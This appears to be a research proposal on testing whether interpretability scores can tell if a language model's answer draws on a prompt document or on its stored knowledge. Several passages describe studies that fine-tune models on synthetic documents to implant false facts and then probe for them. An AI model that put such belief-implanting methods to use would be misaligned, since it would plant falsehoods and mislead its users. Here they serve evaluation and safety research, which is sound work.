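A valid knowledge-use score should also rise gradually with K. To test this, the researchers could give each person 100 biographies and state the birthplace in 0, 5, 20 or 100 of them. K should rise with the number of statements, since *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the link between repetition in training and memorisation as the most widely corroborated result in its field. Uncertainty should fall as the number of statements rises, so a knowledge-use score that mostly measures uncertainty would fall too.

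One version of the document could say that Orrell "may have been born in Lisbon", another that he "was born in Lisbon", and a third could add supporting details. C should increase from one version to the next, even though the first two are worded almost identically. There is good reason to expect an effect, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a single sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the average probability of the document's answer in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. The study could also vary the document's plausibility, since *Task Matters* (2025) found that models kept to their own knowledge more often when the passage was less plausible.

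If the test fails to raise C in a particular model, the result is not evidence for or against the score's validity. The predictions should therefore be about how the score relates to C or K, not to the experimenter's label for the document.

### Switching the source while the text stays the same

The three copies differ in what their weights hold, while the steering test changes which source a single copy uses. As in *Context or Knowledge*, the researchers would use some kinds of fact to find directions that move the model towards the document or towards memory, then apply those directions while the model answers questions about other kinds. That experiment swapped groups such as capitals and languages with groups such as authors and painters. The edit has to come before the layers used to compute the score. A cache transplant after the answer would be too late to change how the model produced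 it.

The most informative case is when the document and the model's memory both give Lisbon as the answer, because the answer and the rest of the text then stay the same during the edit. To check whether the source changed, the researchers would compute C and K again with the edit in place. If the edit made the model rely on its memory instead of the document, C should fall and K should rise, and the two scores should change with them.

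Random edits of equal size are the control, and they should usually leave C, K and both scores unchanged. Some will have an effect by accident, as some did in *Context or Knowledge*. The researchers should keep those cases, because a valid score should follow C and K whatever changes them. They should report broken answers separately, since up to 9.3% of the steered answers in that experiment contained neither the document's value nor the remembered one.

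A further check could use a model that Sutradhar and Roger (2026) made for safety testing in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag before each document stating the fact. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the model often asserted it as its own knowledge. On simple questions, it did so in 9% of answers before fine-tuning, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The weights don't contain the new facts, so these answers must come from the prompt. A valid context-use score should be high for these answers, while a score that tracks whether the model treats a fact as its own would be low.

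### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking several measures at once by measuring several traits, each with more than one method, and correlating all the results. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ, and they should agree more than measures of different traits that use the same method.

The table applies this to three traits and two methods, with invented numbers. "Score" means a number computed from the model's internal state. "Test" means a result from changing the source or sampling the answer repeatedly. The test results are C for context use, K for knowledge use, and variation among answers for uncertainty. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a measure's results agree when researchers rephrase the question.

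| | Score: context | Score: knowledge | Score: uncertainty | Test: context | Test: knowledge | Test: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score: context | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Score: knowledge | −0.30 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Score: uncertainty | −0.25 | 0.75 | (0.92) | | | |
| Test: context | **0.65** | −0.30 | −0.15 | (0.85) | | |
| Test: knowledge | −0.25 | **0.20** | −0.10 | −0.40 | (0.84) | |
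| Test: uncertainty | −0.20 | 0.60 | **0.70** | −0.15 | −0.05 | (0.90) |

The bold figures compare the same trait across methods. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Reliabilities should be the highest figures, and each bold figure should exceed the others in its row and column of the block that compares the methods. The context-use score meets these criteria, with a bold figure of 0.65. The knowledge-use score correlates only 0.20 with K, but 0.60 with variation among answers and 0.75 with the uncertainty score, so it mainly measures uncertainty.

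*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) required the same-trait correlation to exceed the other correlations in its row and column of that block by more than 0.40 on average. If we ignore minus signs, the context-use score just passes, because its same-trait correlation is 0.65 and the others average 0.225. The knowledge-use score fails, because its same-trait correlation is below the average of the others, which is about 0.31.

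Low correlations between different traits mean little unless the same-trait correlations are high. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two ways of measuring psychological traits from text had an average same-trait correlation of only 0.06. The correlations between different traits were also low, as one would expect from two sets of unrelated numbers.

Pooling data can also produce misleading correlations. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, found average correlations of 0.738 for the same symptom across methods and 0.309 for different symptoms within a method. Subtracting each participant's average reduced these to 0.620 and −0.069, so the apparent overlap between symptoms came from differences between participants. The study proposed here should likewise subtract each condition's average. Otherwise, two scores could correlate merely because both are higher when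 the prompt states the fact.

The score and the measure it is tested against also have to use different methods. LUMINA's context score and C both compare the model's predictions under two documents, so some of their agreement would come from the shared procedure. A fairer test would compare LUMINA's score with how hard researchers have to push the model towards memory before it abandons the document's answer when the two conflict.

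### Analysis

The unit of analysis should be the fact, not the token. Each fact appears in several conditions and phrasings, which a mixed-effects model can take into account:

score = b₀ + b₁C + b₂K + b₃U + b₄S + copy + person + phrasing + error

U is uncertainty and S is the similarity between answer and document. The terms for person and phrasing let the average score vary from one person or question to another, so these differences aren't counted as effects of the source. For a valid context-use score, b₁ should be clearly positive and the other three coefficients close to zero. For a valid knowledge-use score, b₂ should be the clearly positive one and the other three close to zero.

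An equivalence test can show that a coefficient is close to zero. An ordinary significance test can't, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real effect. In an equivalence test, the researchers decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.1 standard deviations, and conclude that the score stayed the same only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. An interval from −0.04 to 0.06 would pass, but one from −0.05 to 0.25 would leave the question open, even though the result would be "not significant" in an ordinary test. If the true difference is zero, about 860 facts measured in both conditions give an 80% chance of passing. A group of 1,000 people would be enough for one comparison if the model learned most of the facts.

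Before collecting results, researchers should register their predictions, the margins and the rule for excluding facts. They should report the main results both for all facts and for only those the model demonstrably learned. Analyses added later can still be useful if readers can tell which ones they are. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) labels two analyses added during revision as not preregistered.

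Researchers should make choices such as which heads and layers to include using one set of models and tasks, then test the score on others. Including several versions of each model would help, because a score validated on one version might not work on another. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, on questions about capitals, instruction training raised Ministral-3's share of answers from memory by 41 percentage points, while reasoning training lowered it by 14.

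### Results that would refute a score

A context-use score would fail if it were higher for the document that merely mentions Lisbon than for the one that rules out Oslo. A knowledge-use score would fail if it were higher for guesses than for recalled facts, or if an equivalence test showed it was the same in copies that had learned the fact and copies that hadn't. Either score would fail if it changed as much under matched random edits that left C and K unchanged as it did under real switches.

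The existing scores seem likely to do poorly on some of these tests. The mention of Lisbon could distort Sun and colleagues' context score, and guesses could distort LUMINA's knowledge score, because that score rises with entropy. LUMINA's context score might also be near zero when the sources agree and C is high. That would refute the claim that it measures whether the model would follow a changed document, but not the claim that it measures whether the model could answer without a document. LUMINA's developers would have to choose between these claims before seeing the results.

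A score could also pass on average but be too noisy to use on single answers. The study should therefore report how often the score identifies which source an individual answer depends on more, so users can decide whether that is enough for their purpose.

### How training changes the choice of source

The fine-tuning in this design could itself change how much a model relies on documents. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions in fields such as law and health. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all came from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from that field did better when tested with supporting documents, and worse when tested with misleading documents or none.

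They found a similar drawback in pretraining. They trained models of up to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, in windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on questions without documents peaked at windows of around 2,048 tokens and then declined. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that a model gains less from storing a fact if it can usually find it in the text. They also prove that a longer context can't raise the minimum information the weights must hold to reach a given error rate, since a model can always ignore the extra text. The proof shows that less storage is possible, but it doesn't show that training will produce it.

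Fine-tuning only some of a model's layers is another way to change reliance deliberately. When Uzunoglu and colleagues updated only the feed-forward layers, the models did better without documents and were harder to mislead with false ones. When they updated only the attention layers, the models made better use of supporting documents but were easier to mislead. This partly supports Sun and colleagues' division between attention and feed-forward networks. It doesn't show that a feed-forward layer's activity during one answer measures recall, but a valid pair of scores should differ between the two kinds of model in the expected direction.

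The main study should train all three copies on the same mixture of text, without documents in the prompt, so that any general shift towards relying on memory would affect them equally.

### Do fine-tuned facts behave like ordinary knowledge?

The design also assumes that models store taught facts in much the same way as facts learned in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about false facts, 40,000 per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model used most of these facts in related tasks and defended them in debate. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five plausible events set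 before that date.

An invented person's birthplace contradicts nothing the model has learned, so it should resemble the plausible facts that the probes missed. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, which would be impractical for 3,000 people, but they were mostly overriding existing beliefs or implanting detailed stories, which is harder than teaching one new detail.

Fine-tuning has side effects even when it works. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the training topic in the activations of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, even on unrelated text. Mixing in pretraining data removed most of these traces but sometimes made the fine-tuning less effective. Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Using three similarly trained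 copies helps, because traces they share can't explain a difference between them. The researchers should still test each copy on real and invented names.

### Larger models and models that reason

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can record its activations, so the main obstacle is computing power. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama with LoRA, which adds small matrices to the original weights, and read its hidden states at layer 35. The three copies could likewise share one set of original weights, each with its own added matrices. Storing a trillion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, and training it takes more. It would be sensible to run the full design on models of up to 70 billion parameters and a reduced version on one of the largest open models. Only the developer of a closed model could run the study on that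 model.

A model that reasons before it answers may recall "Lisbon" from its weights, write it in its reasoning and then copy it into the final answer. The city is then in the context, although it came from memory. The researchers should compute the scores both where the city first appears as the model's conclusion and at the final answer. A high context-use score at the final answer would be correct, but it would reflect the model's use of its own reasoning. In Slocum and colleagues' work on Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had little effect on implanted beliefs, which suggests that taught facts would persist through the reasoning.

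### The objection that invented facts are unnatural

Few people ask a model to choose between two birthplaces of a fictional man. Real documents are longer and less clear, and, as Augenstein noted, they rarely conflict with what the model knows. Her group also found that documents changed models' answers less often for facts that vary over time than for facts that never change. Since the terms of a subscription plan vary over time, results for birthplaces, which are fixed, might overstate how readily a model follows new terms.

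How rare real conflicts are depends on what counts as a conflict. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared the answer in a document with the answer a model gave without the document. For Llama-2-7B, the two answers conflicted on 28% to 82% of questions, depending on the dataset. Some of these conflicts may be wrong guesses on questions whose answers the model never learned, which is another reason to establish what is in the weights.

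The objection limits what a success would prove, but if a score can't identify an answer's source even when the researchers control both sources, there is no good reason to trust it in ordinary use. A score that passes would still need a trial with real documents. The researchers could collect pages with facts that changed after the model was trained, such as prices and office-holders, and alter the relevant detail in half of them. If the score is valid there too, it should predict which answers change with the page.
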